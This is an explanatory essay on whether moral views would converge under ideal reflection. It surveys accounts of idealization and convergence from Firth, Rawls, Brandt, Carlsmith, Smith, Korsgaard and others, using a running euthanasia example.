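# Would moral views converge under ideal reflection? Access to the good, wealth and education

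## What it would mean for moral views to converge

Moral views converge when people who start with different ones come to hold the same views, or nearly the same. Philosophers ask whether this would happen under ideal reflection, which means thinking about what matters under improved conditions, such as full information, consistency, ample time and freedom from bias. They also ask whether the shared views would be correct. In antiquity, Sextus Empiricus observed that what one person thinks good another thinks bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021). Some modern philosophers answer that people disagree because they know too little or have thought too little, and that better thinking would lead them to agree.

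Suppose Marta and Owen disagree about whether their country should legalise euthanasia. Marta opposes it because she expects relatives and hospitals to pressure old and disabled patients to ask for death. Owen supports it because he expects safeguards to prevent that. If both accepted good records from places where euthanasia is legal, Marta would drop her objection if such pressure was rare, and Owen would drop his support if it was common. Their views would converge because they already agreed about what matters. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a similar case in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future will come to aim at the good, and they think much apparent moral disagreement is like it.

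In a version of the case with one change, Marta thinks that a doctor who deliberately ends a patient's life does wrong even when the patient asks for it, the suffering is severe and nobody has applied any pressure. Owen thinks the patient's wish settles the matter. The records would not resolve this disagreement, because the two would disagree about a single case even if both knew every fact of it. Davis gives similar examples in *An Alternative to Relativism*, such as whether the death penalty is immoral even if it deters, and whether it is wrong to eat animals that die instantly and without pain. He thinks it is possible that no amount of information and philosophical work would bring thoughtful people to complete agreement on these questions.

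Still, ideal reflection can end a dispute that agreement on the consequences does not. Marta may be repeating what her parents taught her. Owen may have a dying relative and want things to end. Perhaps neither has checked whether their view of euthanasia fits with their views on suicide or on patients who refuse treatment. Philosophers who expect convergence point to failings like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a moral disagreement "radical" only if it would persist in ideal circumstances. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson, Atuire and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase more broadly, and counts intransigence under ideal conditions as one of seven marks, along with others such as emotional intensity and growing polarisation. The narrower sense is the relevant one here, and nobody can tell from how heated a dispute is whether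 it would persist under ideal reflection.

### Four questions in one

"Would moral views converge?" runs several questions together, and a person can sensibly say yes to one and no to another.

Moral convergence could mean that people come to share beliefs, motives or just choices. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argues in *Moral Epistemology* that in science we seek convergence of belief, while in moral thought we seek a practical and motivational convergence, because people with conflicting desires have to find standards they can live by together. People can also make the same choices for different reasons. Nagel's example is property rights, which Locke saw as part of a natural right to equal liberty and Hume saw as conventions justified by promoting security and the general welfare. Followers of the two can agree about the central cases but disagree about how much discretion owners should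 have, because they extend different principles to the new question. So if two people vote the same way in a referendum, that is weak evidence that they share a moral view.

Claims of convergence also differ in whose views are supposed to converge. Nagel notes that people differ over whether morality seeks answers for one community, for all human beings, or for all rational beings, who could include nonhumans. The wider the group, the fewer explanations there are for its agreement. A common upbringing might explain agreement within a culture, and a common psychology might explain agreement among humans, but neither would explain agreement between humans and reasoning beings with an entirely separate history. The smallest case is one person who reflects on two different days and may or may not reach the same conclusion.

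People's starting points matter as well as the size of the group. If two members of the same church still agree after a year of hard thought, that is weaker evidence of convergence than if a utilitarian and a Kantian start far apart and come to agree. A utilitarian judges acts by the total welfare they produce. A Kantian holds that some ways of treating a person are wrong even when they would raise that total. A starting point includes both a person's opinions and their habits of reflection, such as how readily they give up a strong intuition for the sake of a simple principle.

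The last question is which conditions to assume. The philosopher David Wiggins, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." What this claim implies depends largely on what counts as "favourable". If the conditions are too modest, a failure to agree tells us little, because people may have been tired or misinformed. If they are so generous that they include freedom from moral error, agreement follows by definition. MacAskill and Moorhouse add conditions about the world rather than the thinker. By "reasonably good conditions" they mean that nothing blocks people from acting on what they conclude. Their blockers include extinction, early decisions that later generations cannot undo, false ideas that spread better than true ones, and a future that evolutionary forces shape without anyone choosing it.

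How close two views must be to count as the same also depends on the purpose. Legislators can pass a euthanasia law if their views roughly overlap. MacAskill and Moorhouse need a much closer match because they assume that only a narrow range of possible futures captures most of the value humanity could achieve. On that assumption, a small remaining disagreement can mean losing much of that value.

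### Agreement and truth

In a hypothetical country, everyone, including debtors and their children, accepts that a creditor may sell a debtor's children to recover the debt. The country's philosophers, who all start from the premise that children are family property, find nothing wrong with the practice after long study. If selling children is wrong, the people of this country have converged on a mistaken moral view, so they lack accurate convergence, which is convergence on the correct moral views.

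Davis uses the term "convergentism" for what he takes to be the common-sense picture of moral belief. On this picture, moral beliefs can be true or false, their truth is not relative to anybody, and everyone would converge on the truth under ideal conditions for finding things out. These claims are separable, since there could be agreement without truth, as in the country of debtors, or moral truths that no one ever finds. Few philosophers like the second possibility. Russ Shafer-Landau, again in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls a realism with inaccessible moral facts "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal".

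Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Moral anti-realism denies this. Some anti-realists hold that every positive moral claim is false. Others hold that a moral conviction is an attitude, something like a desire, rather than a belief, so Marta and Owen clash as two people do when they want incompatible things. Subjectivists tie moral claims to the preferences of the person who makes them. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, academic philosophers often classify subjectivism as a weak form of realism, but it is anti-realist on the definitions above because it offers no moral truths independent of what people want.

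Accurate convergence is easy to define for a realist but harder for a subjectivist. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that, on the simplest subjectivism, other people's views converge accurately only if they move toward your present preferences, which can hardly happen for everyone at once because people's preferences conflict. On a more refined subjectivism, what counts is what an idealized version of you would prefer, so accurate convergence requires different people's idealized selves to prefer the same things.

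If you find the idea of independent moral truth confused, you can follow MacAskill and Moorhouse and ask about predictions instead. Would beings who started with very different moral views end up agreeing, or only beings whose views were similar to begin with? And would you endorse the views they reached? Most of the dispute remains when it is put in these terms.

### Being moved by what one believes

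Someone may reach the right moral view and do nothing about it. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates the person who makes it, and externalists deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary internalists claim only that the judgement provides some motivation, which depression, weakness of will or a stronger desire can defeat. So neither camp expects right belief to guarantee right action. They disagree about whether a clear-headed person could judge something wrong and have no motivation at all to avoid it.

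People can also differ in what they are aiming at when they try to do good. Suppose Alice works to help the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, she wants to do good *de re*, meaning that she wants a particular thing that happens to be good, or that she thinks is good. If she would switch, she is promoting the good *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. *Convergence and Compromise* gives an everyday parallel in a footnote. Bob may ask for the manager because the manager is his friend, or because he has a complaint for whoever the manager is. He has a motive to find out who holds the job only in the second case.

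The parallel shows that a person with *de re* motives can follow a moral argument with interest yet have no reason to act on its conclusion, while a person with the *de dicto* motive has a reason to reflect in the first place. The same essay allows that, on strong forms of realism, reflection might produce the *de dicto* motive in people who don't start with it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse combine these pieces in the term WAM-convergence, which stands for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It means that most people with power come to an accurate understanding of what makes the future good, and are significantly motivated to promote the good *de dicto*. It is a strong claim that this would happen under good conditions. If it were true, even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising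 number of their early readers believed this. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think WAM-convergence is unlikely.

Each part of it can fail while the other two hold:

- **Widespread.** A small minority finds the correct view and acts on it, and everyone else goes another way. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this case seriously, since a minority might still achieve a lot by trading with the rest.
- **Accurate.** Nearly everyone comes to share one view and works hard for it, and the view is wrong. Strong motivation makes this worse.
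- **Motivational.** Nearly everyone holds the correct view and few do anything about it. Many people already believe that they ought to give more to charity, and do not.

### Access to the good

The phrase "access to the good" has no settled meaning in philosophy. This report uses it to mean the ability to recognise what is good by reflecting. The definition leaves open whether recognising the good motivates a person, so as not to prejudge the dispute between internalists and externalists. A person can have this ability without using it. Marta, for example, could have access to the truth about euthanasia but never spend an hour thinking about it.

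With access defined this way, the hopeful prediction about ideal reflection depends on four claims: there is something to find, reflection reaches it, people are moved by what they find, and enough people do the reflecting. The prediction fails if any of these is false, so moderate confidence in each claim does not justify the same confidence in the prediction. To use invented numbers, if each claim has a 70% chance of being true given the claims before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%.

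People might come to agree about morality even if there were no moral truth to find. They might agree because they share a psychology or because they pressure one another to conform.

### Wei Dai's six possibilities

Wei Dai's short online essay *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes six positions, ordered roughly from the most convergence to the least. This list is more useful here than philosophers' labels, which don't correspond neatly to predictions about convergence. Dai says he is uncertain which position is right. He states some of the predictions below outright, and the rest follow from his descriptions.

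| What would be the case | Dai's label | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what preferences one should have, and advanced species tend to discover them. | Realist and internalist | Most intelligent beings come to share similar preferences. Exceptions, such as an agent that wants only to make paperclips, are rare or weak. |
| There are facts about what everyone should value. A part of most minds can discover them and finds them motivating, but it lacks full control. | Realist and externalist | Shared moral values, mixed with values peculiar to each being. |
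| No facts about what everyone should value, but facts about how to turn emotions, drives and circular preferences into proper preferences. | Relativist | A right answer for each person. Answers match only where people's raw material is alike. |
| No facts of that kind either, but each person's reflection settles down. | Subjectivist | Each person reaches a stable view. Nothing ensures that two people reach the same one. |
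| Reflection does not settle down even for one person. | Moral anti-realist | The outcome may turn on a cup of coffee, or on which argument a person happened to meet first. |
| No normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational. | Normative anti-realist | No reason to expect agreement, and no correct standard of good reasoning to appeal to. |

The relativist and subjectivist rows look alike, and a reader asked Dai in the comments on *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* what separates them. Dai replied that if there are facts about how to form preferences, a person could reflect, arrive at a stable view and still have done it wrong, which isn't possible in the subjectivist case.

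Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose theory of ethics Dai tries to classify, objected that internalism and realism should be treated as separate questions. He also said that the "externalist" option is really a weaker internalism, and he seems to be right. Under that option, moral facts motivate the part of the mind that grasps them, and other desires then compete with that motivation, which most internalists already allow. Dai also sets aside agreement that comes from bargaining. Two parties can reach a compromise while their values remain as far apart as before.

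The table has no separate row for the view that humans would converge with one another on reflection but other intelligent beings would not converge with them. When a commenter proposed adding it, Dai replied that it was a subdivision of the listed options in which no facts about value bind everyone. That classification is fair, but it puts people who expect all humans to agree in the same row as people who expect no two humans to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the humans-only view as a separate scenario and call it commonly held. They doubt it because they think the preferences humans share are too unspecific to lead different people to the same views on reflection.

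## How ideal reflection is defined

Predicting what people would think under ideal reflection requires a definition of ideal reflection. Philosophers have offered several, some to explain what makes an act right, some to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it, and some only to describe how to do moral philosophy. These definitions differ in what they improve about the thinker, and the same person could end up with different values under two of them.

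### Five versions

In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly at once, has no personal stake and no special feelings for anyone involved, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral knowledge because the definition would be circular if the observer had to know already which acts were right. He also left out the values of whoever is asking, so two people who disagree about euthanasia would consult the same observer. But normal human beings can differ in temperament, and if two ideal observers could react differently to euthanasia, Firth's definition would give no way to choose between them.

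The other versions start from a particular person. John Rawls's method, called reflective equilibrium, starts from that person's moral judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls admits only considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for general principles that fit these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises one of them, and continues until everything fits. In a narrow equilibrium, the initial judgements hardly change. In a wide one, which Rawls preferred, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. The person may end up with a completely different moral outlook. Ideally the person would consider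 every plausible principle, though Rawls doubted that anyone could.

Richard Brandt objected to starting from the moral judgements people feel sure of, because nobody had given a reason to think those judgements credible. In 1979 he proposed testing desires instead. The person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind, at moments when they bear on the desire, and makes no mistakes of logic. The person does not need to ask what is right or good. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. For example, a man who avoids all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the aversion after dwelling on how rarely dogs bite.

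Peter Railton's 1986 version adds an adviser who is just like you, except that he knows everything about you and your circumstances and never reasons badly. On Railton's account, your good depends on what this adviser would want you to want, which may differ from what he wants for himself. For example, he could want you to buy a dictionary even though he doesn't need one.

David Lewis (1989) required less knowledge and more imagination. For him, something is a value if we would want to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible. He asks what we would want to desire because a smoker can desire a cigarette and wish that he did not. David Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis requires perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. A woman deciding whether to have children would need to grasp what her days with them would be like, but she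 would not need to know the chemistry of Neptune.

### One person, two methods

Suppose Marta believes that a doctor must never deliberately end a patient's life. She also believes that a doctor may switch off a ventilator when the patient asks, because the patient's wish decides the matter. When she compares these beliefs, she wonders why the patient's wish decides whether the ventilator stays on but not whether the doctor may give a lethal injection.

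In reflective equilibrium, Marta's principles have to fit her considered judgements. Suppose she is surest of her judgement about killing. She then gives up the principle that the patient's wish always decides, and adopts the principle that patients may refuse anything a doctor does to them but cannot authorise a doctor to kill them. The new principle fits her judgements about both the ventilator and the injection, and it explains why she still opposes euthanasia.

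Brandt's procedure gives no special weight to her certainty about killing. Suppose she acquired her aversion to it as a child, from her grandmother's stories about doctors who killed patients against their will. Over several weeks, she pictures in detail what happens when a dying patient asks for a lethal injection and receives it, and how little this resembles the stories. Her aversion fades, but her concern for patients' wishes remains after she examines it in the same way, and she ends up supporting euthanasia.

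In a wide reflective equilibrium, Marta could think about where her conviction came from and decide to discount it, and her aversion might survive Brandt's procedure. But she could follow both methods correctly and get opposite answers, because only reflective equilibrium counts her confidence in a judgement in its favour.

She could also get opposite answers from the same method by considering cases and principles in a different order. If she had thought about the ventilator first and become attached to the principle that patients decide, she might have given up the ban on killing when she reached it. This is called path dependence. Rawls accepted that one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of reflection may affect which principles the person settles on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites an experiment in which the order and wording of cases swayed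 professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. This suggests that ordinary care and training are not enough to prevent the effect, but it leaves open whether ideal reasoners would do better.

Even unlimited time might not be enough for someone to compare all their possible experiences. Sobel had argued in earlier work that nobody could have an accurate idea of all their possible first kisses, because after a few they could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anybody. Some experiences change the person comparing them, so no order of having them would be neutral.

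### Why the ideal self should count for more

All these philosophers give more authority to the attitudes people would have after some improvement than to those they have now. A moral realist can easily explain why. If some acts are right whatever anyone thinks, clearer thinking is a way to find out which. Idealizing subjectivists cannot use this explanation. They hold that what an idealized version of a person would value determines what is valuable for that person. David Enoch (2005) challenges them in *Why idealize?* to find another explanation.

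Sobel quotes Enoch's example of a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery before relying on the watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch made it noon by showing noon, a weak battery could not make the watch wrong, so there would be no reason to charge it. Similarly, if Marta's attitudes make things valuable for her, why should she correct them before relying on them?

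Subjectivists can answer that without idealization their theory gives absurd results. Bernard Williams imagined someone who wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, when it is actually petrol. A theory based on actual desires would imply that this person has a reason to drink petrol. Enoch grants that idealizing gives more plausible results, but he thinks subjectivists need a better reason than that to change their theory. Lewis had offered the reason that idealizing matches what people already do, since they try to imagine something more fully when they are unsure whether it is worth wanting. Enoch responds that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is a fact about value to discover. He concedes that subjectivists are in a better position if they openly say they are revising ordinary thinking about value.

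Sobel thinks there is a simpler reason to idealize, which is that people who know more and imagine better have a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the person rinse their mouth between samples, check that they were equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The tester is trying to establish what each flavour tastes like to this person, and doesn't have to assume that there is a flavour the person ought to prefer. Sobel applies the same reasoning to larger choices. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing how badly suited they are, in which case she in a sense wants the marriage she has pictured rather than the one she would get.

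This is a good answer if ideal reflection consists of information and vivid imagination, but it does less to justify the other improvements philosophers often add, such as consistency and impartiality. Marta could have an accurate idea of her options and still not know whether to give up a firm judgement for a simple principle, or how far to set her own interests aside. Anyone who includes consistency or impartiality in ideal reflection has to defend them separately.

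Even the case for information is disputed. Enoch maintains his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. In *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, Jian (2020) raises a related problem for followers of Hume, who say that reason cannot tell people what to want. Jian argues that they cannot reject misinformed desires without relying on a rational principle about what people may desire, the kind of principle they claim to do without.

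### Choosing the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used to treat idealizing subjectivism as his best guess about ethics. He came to doubt it because he could not find a satisfactory way to say which idealization matters.

Carlsmith contrasts people with a robot that has the goal of making paperclips written into its program. The robot could learn a great deal and keep the same goal, and anyone could find out what it valued by reading the program. Humans, he assumes, have no such program. They have desires, habits and intuitions, many of which conflict, and reflection is supposed to turn these into coherent values. Subjectivists therefore can't pick the procedure that preserves a person's true values, because on their view a person has no true values until the procedure has been specified. But they can't accept just any procedure, since a blow to the head can also change what someone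 values.

The most popular requirement is full information. Carlsmith points out that no human brain could hold it, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, and probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him that would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know how a subjectivist could tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or become an alien who merely started out as Joe.

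He also gives a more ordinary example, a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose you are an altruist and learn that it would do the same to you. Would your ideal self read it? The novel looks like brainwashing to you now, but if you read it, you would think you had learned a better way to live from it. Full information seems to include the novel, and predicting its effect on you doesn't settle whether that effect is an improvement.

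Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure: without reference to the person's attitudes, by the person's actual attitudes, or by the attitudes the person would have if idealized.

If ideal reflection is defined without reference to the person's attitudes, full information is the best candidate, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn from the world. But it leaves too much open. Subjectivists of Carlsmith's kind think people can learn from facts how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. If so, Marta could learn all the remaining facts and still not know which of two conflicting values to give up, and she might give up a different one if she learned the facts in a different order. Philosophers can make the procedure more specific by requiring empathy, say, or a calm mood, but then they need a reason to prefer calm to anger. A realist could say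 that calm people make fewer mistakes about value, but a subjectivist can't say this before settling which attitudes determine value. Carlsmith also considers borrowing standards of reasoning from science, where people can check whether the standards lead to the truth. He asks why simplicity should count in ethics just because it is a good guide in physics.

Carlsmith also worries about how much full information would change a person. An ant that somehow acquired full information would have become something like a god, and it would be strange to say that this god's preferences were what the ant had valued all along. He wonders what makes the human case different.

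**By the person's actual attitudes.** Perhaps Marta should reflect in whatever way she endorses. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" relies partly on this idea, since it appeals to the people we wish we were. But Marta may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about euthanasia. The approach also gives her meta-preferences (her preferences about her own preferences and how to revise them) authority over her other preferences, and nobody has justified that authority. In Carlsmith's example, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but it is also a desire, and it isn't clear why a desire about another desire should automatically take priority. Finally, the approach makes it impossible to be wrong about how to reflect. If a man endorses a way of thinking that would permanently lock in his prejudices, then on this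 view it is the right way for him to think.

Defining ideal reflection by a person's idealized attitudes is circular. To say that someone would reject a way of thinking if he thought about it properly, we already need to know what thinking properly means. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Accepting any procedure that people would endorse after going through it doesn't help either, because victims of competent brainwashing could endorse what was done to them.

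A subjectivist could avoid the circularity by fixing how much reflection counts as ideal. For example, what is valuable for a person might be whatever ten copies of them would want after thinking for a thousand years. Carlsmith finds any such stopping point arbitrary, because the ten copies might make a mistake that a hundred copies, or a billion years, would correct.

In practice, people can proceed in small steps. An exhausted person can sleep first and, once rested, decide what else would help them think. When a reader proposed something like this, Carlsmith agreed that it would be reasonable to trust the improved self over the present one. The reader added that the method becomes less useful once the most obvious problems are fixed, because the person then has to decide which further changes are improvements.

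### Hoping for convergence and tolerating indeterminacy

None of this would matter much if every reasonable procedure led to roughly the same values. Marta could then reflect in any way and order she liked. Carlsmith allows that this might be true but offers no evidence. In a reply to a reader, he called it an empirical question and guessed that where individuals ended up would depend a fair amount on where they started.

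His other suggestion is to tolerate some vagueness. There are bald men even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest. Similarly, Carlsmith's possible ideal selves may disagree about a lot, but hardly any would want him to spend his life eating bricks. So doing that would be a mistake, even if no single ideal self settles what he should do.

This is a sensible reply for someone who wants to avoid terrible choices. It helps less with WAM-convergence, which requires a much closer match. People whose ideal selves all rejected cruelty and brick-eating could still disagree about many other things.

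Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide for themselves which hypothetical selves to listen to. When a friend was upset by the thought that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of *Harry Potter*, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every procedure led to it. Carlsmith is inclined to trust an imagined version of himself who can go anywhere and take as long as he likes, but who is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts imagined selves less as they become harder to understand.

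In *Too many cooks* (2022), the philosopher Alex Horne also gives the final choice to the actual person, but thinks this can rescue idealizing subjectivism. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants good health, close relationships and interesting work, and above all wants to protect the environment. With full information and consistent values, she might become a marine biologist, a green-tech banker or an eco-terrorist. If one ideal Greenie could appreciate all these lives, she might find them equally good and be unable to choose. If no single ideal Greenie could, the actual Greenie has several ideal selves, and some would be horrified by others.

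Horne considers giving priority to the ideal self most like the actual Greenie. But there are many ways to measure likeness, and Greenie was idealized because her actual self may be badly mistaken. Another option is to let the ideal selves vote. Horne is fairly confident that some voting rule could avoid ties, but Greenie could never work out the result, and might not care about it if she could.

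Horne's preferred solution is to treat the ideal self as a trustee. If Greenie could look over all her ideal selves, she could pick the one she would like to be. She should do what that self would want her to do. Horne thinks her flaws are less worrying at this stage because every candidate is already fully informed and consistent.

As Horne acknowledges, this works only if there is a definite answer to which self Greenie would pick. There may not be one if her choice would depend on her mood or on which self she looked at first. Even if each person would make a definite choice, two people with the same ideal selves could choose differently. Horne's proposal might therefore determine how Greenie should live without giving anyone a reason to expect others to agree with her.

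The claim that people would converge under ideal reflection is incomplete until it specifies the procedure for reflecting. If two people must both accept the verdict of one ideal observer, the procedure guarantees that they will agree about euthanasia, whatever they think now. If each instead works toward a reflective equilibrium from their own convictions, the procedure doesn't guarantee agreement, so any agreement they reached would need an explanation.

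## Convergence because there is a moral truth or rational standard to find

When two people add up the same long column of figures and get different totals, they usually agree after checking their work, because there is a correct total and both can find it. Many philosophers expect moral views to converge for a similar reason. Suppose Marta and Owen disagree about whether a doctor may give a dying patient a lethal injection. If there is a truth about this and both can discover it, then ignorance, bias or bad reasoning must explain their disagreement. Ideal reflection removes these, so it should lead them both to the right answer. A shared upbringing could also make them agree, but it wouldn't guarantee that they were right.

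In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that ethics might be a young subject. He thought that belief in God had held back free moral reasoning, and that non-religious ethics was too new for anyone to predict whether people would all come to agree, as they do in mathematics. This gives us a reason not to despair of agreement, though it is not yet evidence that people will agree. People who disagree about a sum share a method for checking it, whereas Marta and Owen might also disagree about method, such as how much weight to give a firm judgement about a case.

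The argument doesn't need moral truths of the kind realists believe in. If some standard of reasoning binds everyone who reasons, it could lead them to the same moral views just as well. Michael Smith and Christine Korsgaard have looked for such a standard.

### Smith's analysis of moral talk

Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) starts from three claims that are plausible separately but hard to combine. The first is that moral questions have objective answers. The second is that moral judgements are necessarily connected to motivation. The third, which comes from Hume, is that people act because they desire something and believe they can get it by acting, so a belief alone does not move them. If Marta's judgement about euthanasia is a belief about an objective matter, it is unclear why it should motivate her.

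Smith answered that to judge something desirable is to believe that you would want it if your desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Someone who believes this about an outcome but doesn't want it is incoherent, and so is under rational pressure to want it. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) restates the book's requirements for such desires. The person must know which actions lead to which results and vividly imagine those results, and the desires must be suitably general and form a coherent and unified set.

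Two people could meet all these requirements and still want different things. If each person's desires settled what was desirable for that person, morality would be relative. Smith therefore added that something is desirable only if every possible being who met the other requirements would converge in wanting it. If all actual people happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be accidental, and beings who wanted only something else would have a different morality.

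On this analysis, an act is right only if all fully rational agents would want it done in the circumstances. When Marta says that the doctor must not give the injection, she implies that all fully rational agents would want the doctor not to give it. If they would disagree, Marta is mistaken, and so is anyone who says that the doctor ought to give it. People who make moral claims therefore presuppose convergence, but this doesn't show that fully rational agents would converge.

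Smith thought moral views would probably converge. He imagined people arguing about what is desirable, losing confidence in claims that no argument supported, and changing their desires to match their new beliefs. He expected more people to reason this way as religion lost influence and critical thinking improved. He also appealed to what moral argument had achieved in the past.

### Must rational people want the same things?

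Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith justified neither the claim that reasons require convergence nor the claim that convergence is likely. Much depends on what rational agents would have to agree about. Smith prefers beer to wine, and nobody expects full rationality to give everyone his taste. Smith treats a preference as part of a person's circumstances, so he and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the bar with the good wine. Sobel thinks this is a strength of Smith's theory.

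What the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals are a problem for Smith's claim that the desires of all rational agents would converge. Gibbard dislikes spinach, but this is only a taste, because he is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, since he wants himself not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. For desires to converge in Smith's sense, all rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share the ideals. Some ideals have nothing to do with morality, so the agents would have to agree about much more than right and wrong. For example, a man may want himself to dress fashionably even on days when he doesn't feel like it, without thinking that scruffy people are immoral or irrational.

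Sobel also asks why reasons should depend on agreement at all. Smith had worried that without agreement, people who argued about reasons would be talking about different things, and that a desire someone merely happens to have is too arbitrary to justify anything. Sobel replies that two people can argue about what a particular person has reason to do, and one of them can be wrong, just as one of them can be wrong about how red wine affects the body. A liking for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary too, but it is a good reason to order chocolate. On Smith's analysis, a woman who deliberated flawlessly and then learned that other rational beings had ended up with different desires would have no reason to avoid pain, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously.

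Smith could reply that a reason requires agreement only on the particular desire behind it, so a dispute about fashion would not remove reasons to avoid pain. Sobel finds this less absurd but still rejects it. His objection is most convincing for ice cream and pain, where a person's own likes and dislikes seem to be enough to give them reasons. But Marta thinks Owen also has a reason to oppose euthanasia, whatever he wants. Someone could accept what Sobel says about ice cream and still think that moral reasons must hold for everyone. Smith now takes roughly this position.

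### Shinger and Shcanlon

In the 2024 paper, Smith says that he was wrong to demand convergence about non-moral reasons. He also gives up his earlier argument that rational agents would converge about morality. That argument relied on reflective equilibrium, whose conclusions are only as credible as the premises it starts from.

He illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are both excellent at their work. Each studies the other's premises, finds seemingly satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and brings his own beliefs and desires into equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, judging acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

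Smith would like to say that the ideal reasoner among them is the one whose premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable. But he defined the desirable as whatever ideal reasoners would converge on, so he can't use it to pick them out. In 1994 he tried to disqualify people guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not explain what these were without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. He calls the attempt a failure and adds that this difficulty, taken alone, suggests that his whole approach to morality is false.

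Smith's new argument begins with what an agent is and makes no moral assumptions. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for ranking their members. A parasite lives off a host, so a parasite that does this more successfully is better as a parasite. An agent forms beliefs about how to satisfy its desires and acts on those beliefs. In his ranking, the best agents are those who do what they have most reason to do, and do it robustly, meaning that they would still do it if their circumstances changed. He then compares theories of what people have reason to do and, other things being equal, prefers a theory whose ideal agents are more robust.

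For a follower of Hume, ideal agents are well informed, have coherent desires and can control themselves. Smith argues that such agents are fragile, because their ability to do what they have most reason to do depends on circumstances that could easily have been different. A man of twenty who wants only excitement may wreck his health, and at fifty he may be unable to do what he then has most reason to do. Other people may also stop him, unless their desires happen to fit with his, he can dominate them, or they are out of reach.

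Smith responds by making two further desires part of being an ideal agent. Ideal agents want everyone to have the abilities needed to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and they want not to interfere when others use those abilities. A man who lost the second desire would still have a reason not to ruin his own future or anyone else's, and his self-control could get him to act on that reason. Smith also supposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. He concludes that all possible ideal agents share these two desires, so everyone has a reason to help and a reason not to interfere, and beyond that people may live as they like.

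This convergence is narrower than the one Smith promised in 1994, and he admits that the two reasons are vague in content and weight. Marta and Owen could both accept them. The injection would give the patient what he wants now but end his ability to want or do anything later, and Smith's argument gives no exact way to weigh one against the other. Smith suggests that people could make the reasons more precise by agreeing on social rules, or that philosophers could return to reflective equilibrium, starting from these reasons. He doubts that philosophy would remove the need for rules.

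The agreement also follows from what Smith counts as an ideal agent, so the case for convergence depends entirely on his argument from robustness. He postpones showing that no other account does better. A tyrant might accept that he ranks low as an agent and ask why that should bother him, since a tapeworm's high rank as a parasite gives nobody a reason to admire it.

### Could you decline to be an agent?

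The tyrant's question also arises for Korsgaard, who has the most famous version of this strategy, which philosophers call constitutivism. Constitutivists try to derive the norms of reason and morality from what it is to be an agent. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) begins with people's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. They need a reason, and they get their reasons from their conceptions of who they are, such as a parent, a nurse or a citizen. Someone with no such conception would have no reasons and could not act. But people need these identities only because they are human, that is, reflective animals who must have reasons to act. Korsgaard therefore concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all" (reprinted in Philosophy News).

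To get from there to morality, she has to show that people must also value the humanity of others. She argues that reasons are public by nature, as the meanings of words are, so nobody can have reasons that count only for themselves. If she is right, a slave trader who gives weight to his own humanity but none to his captives' has misunderstood what his reasons commit him to.

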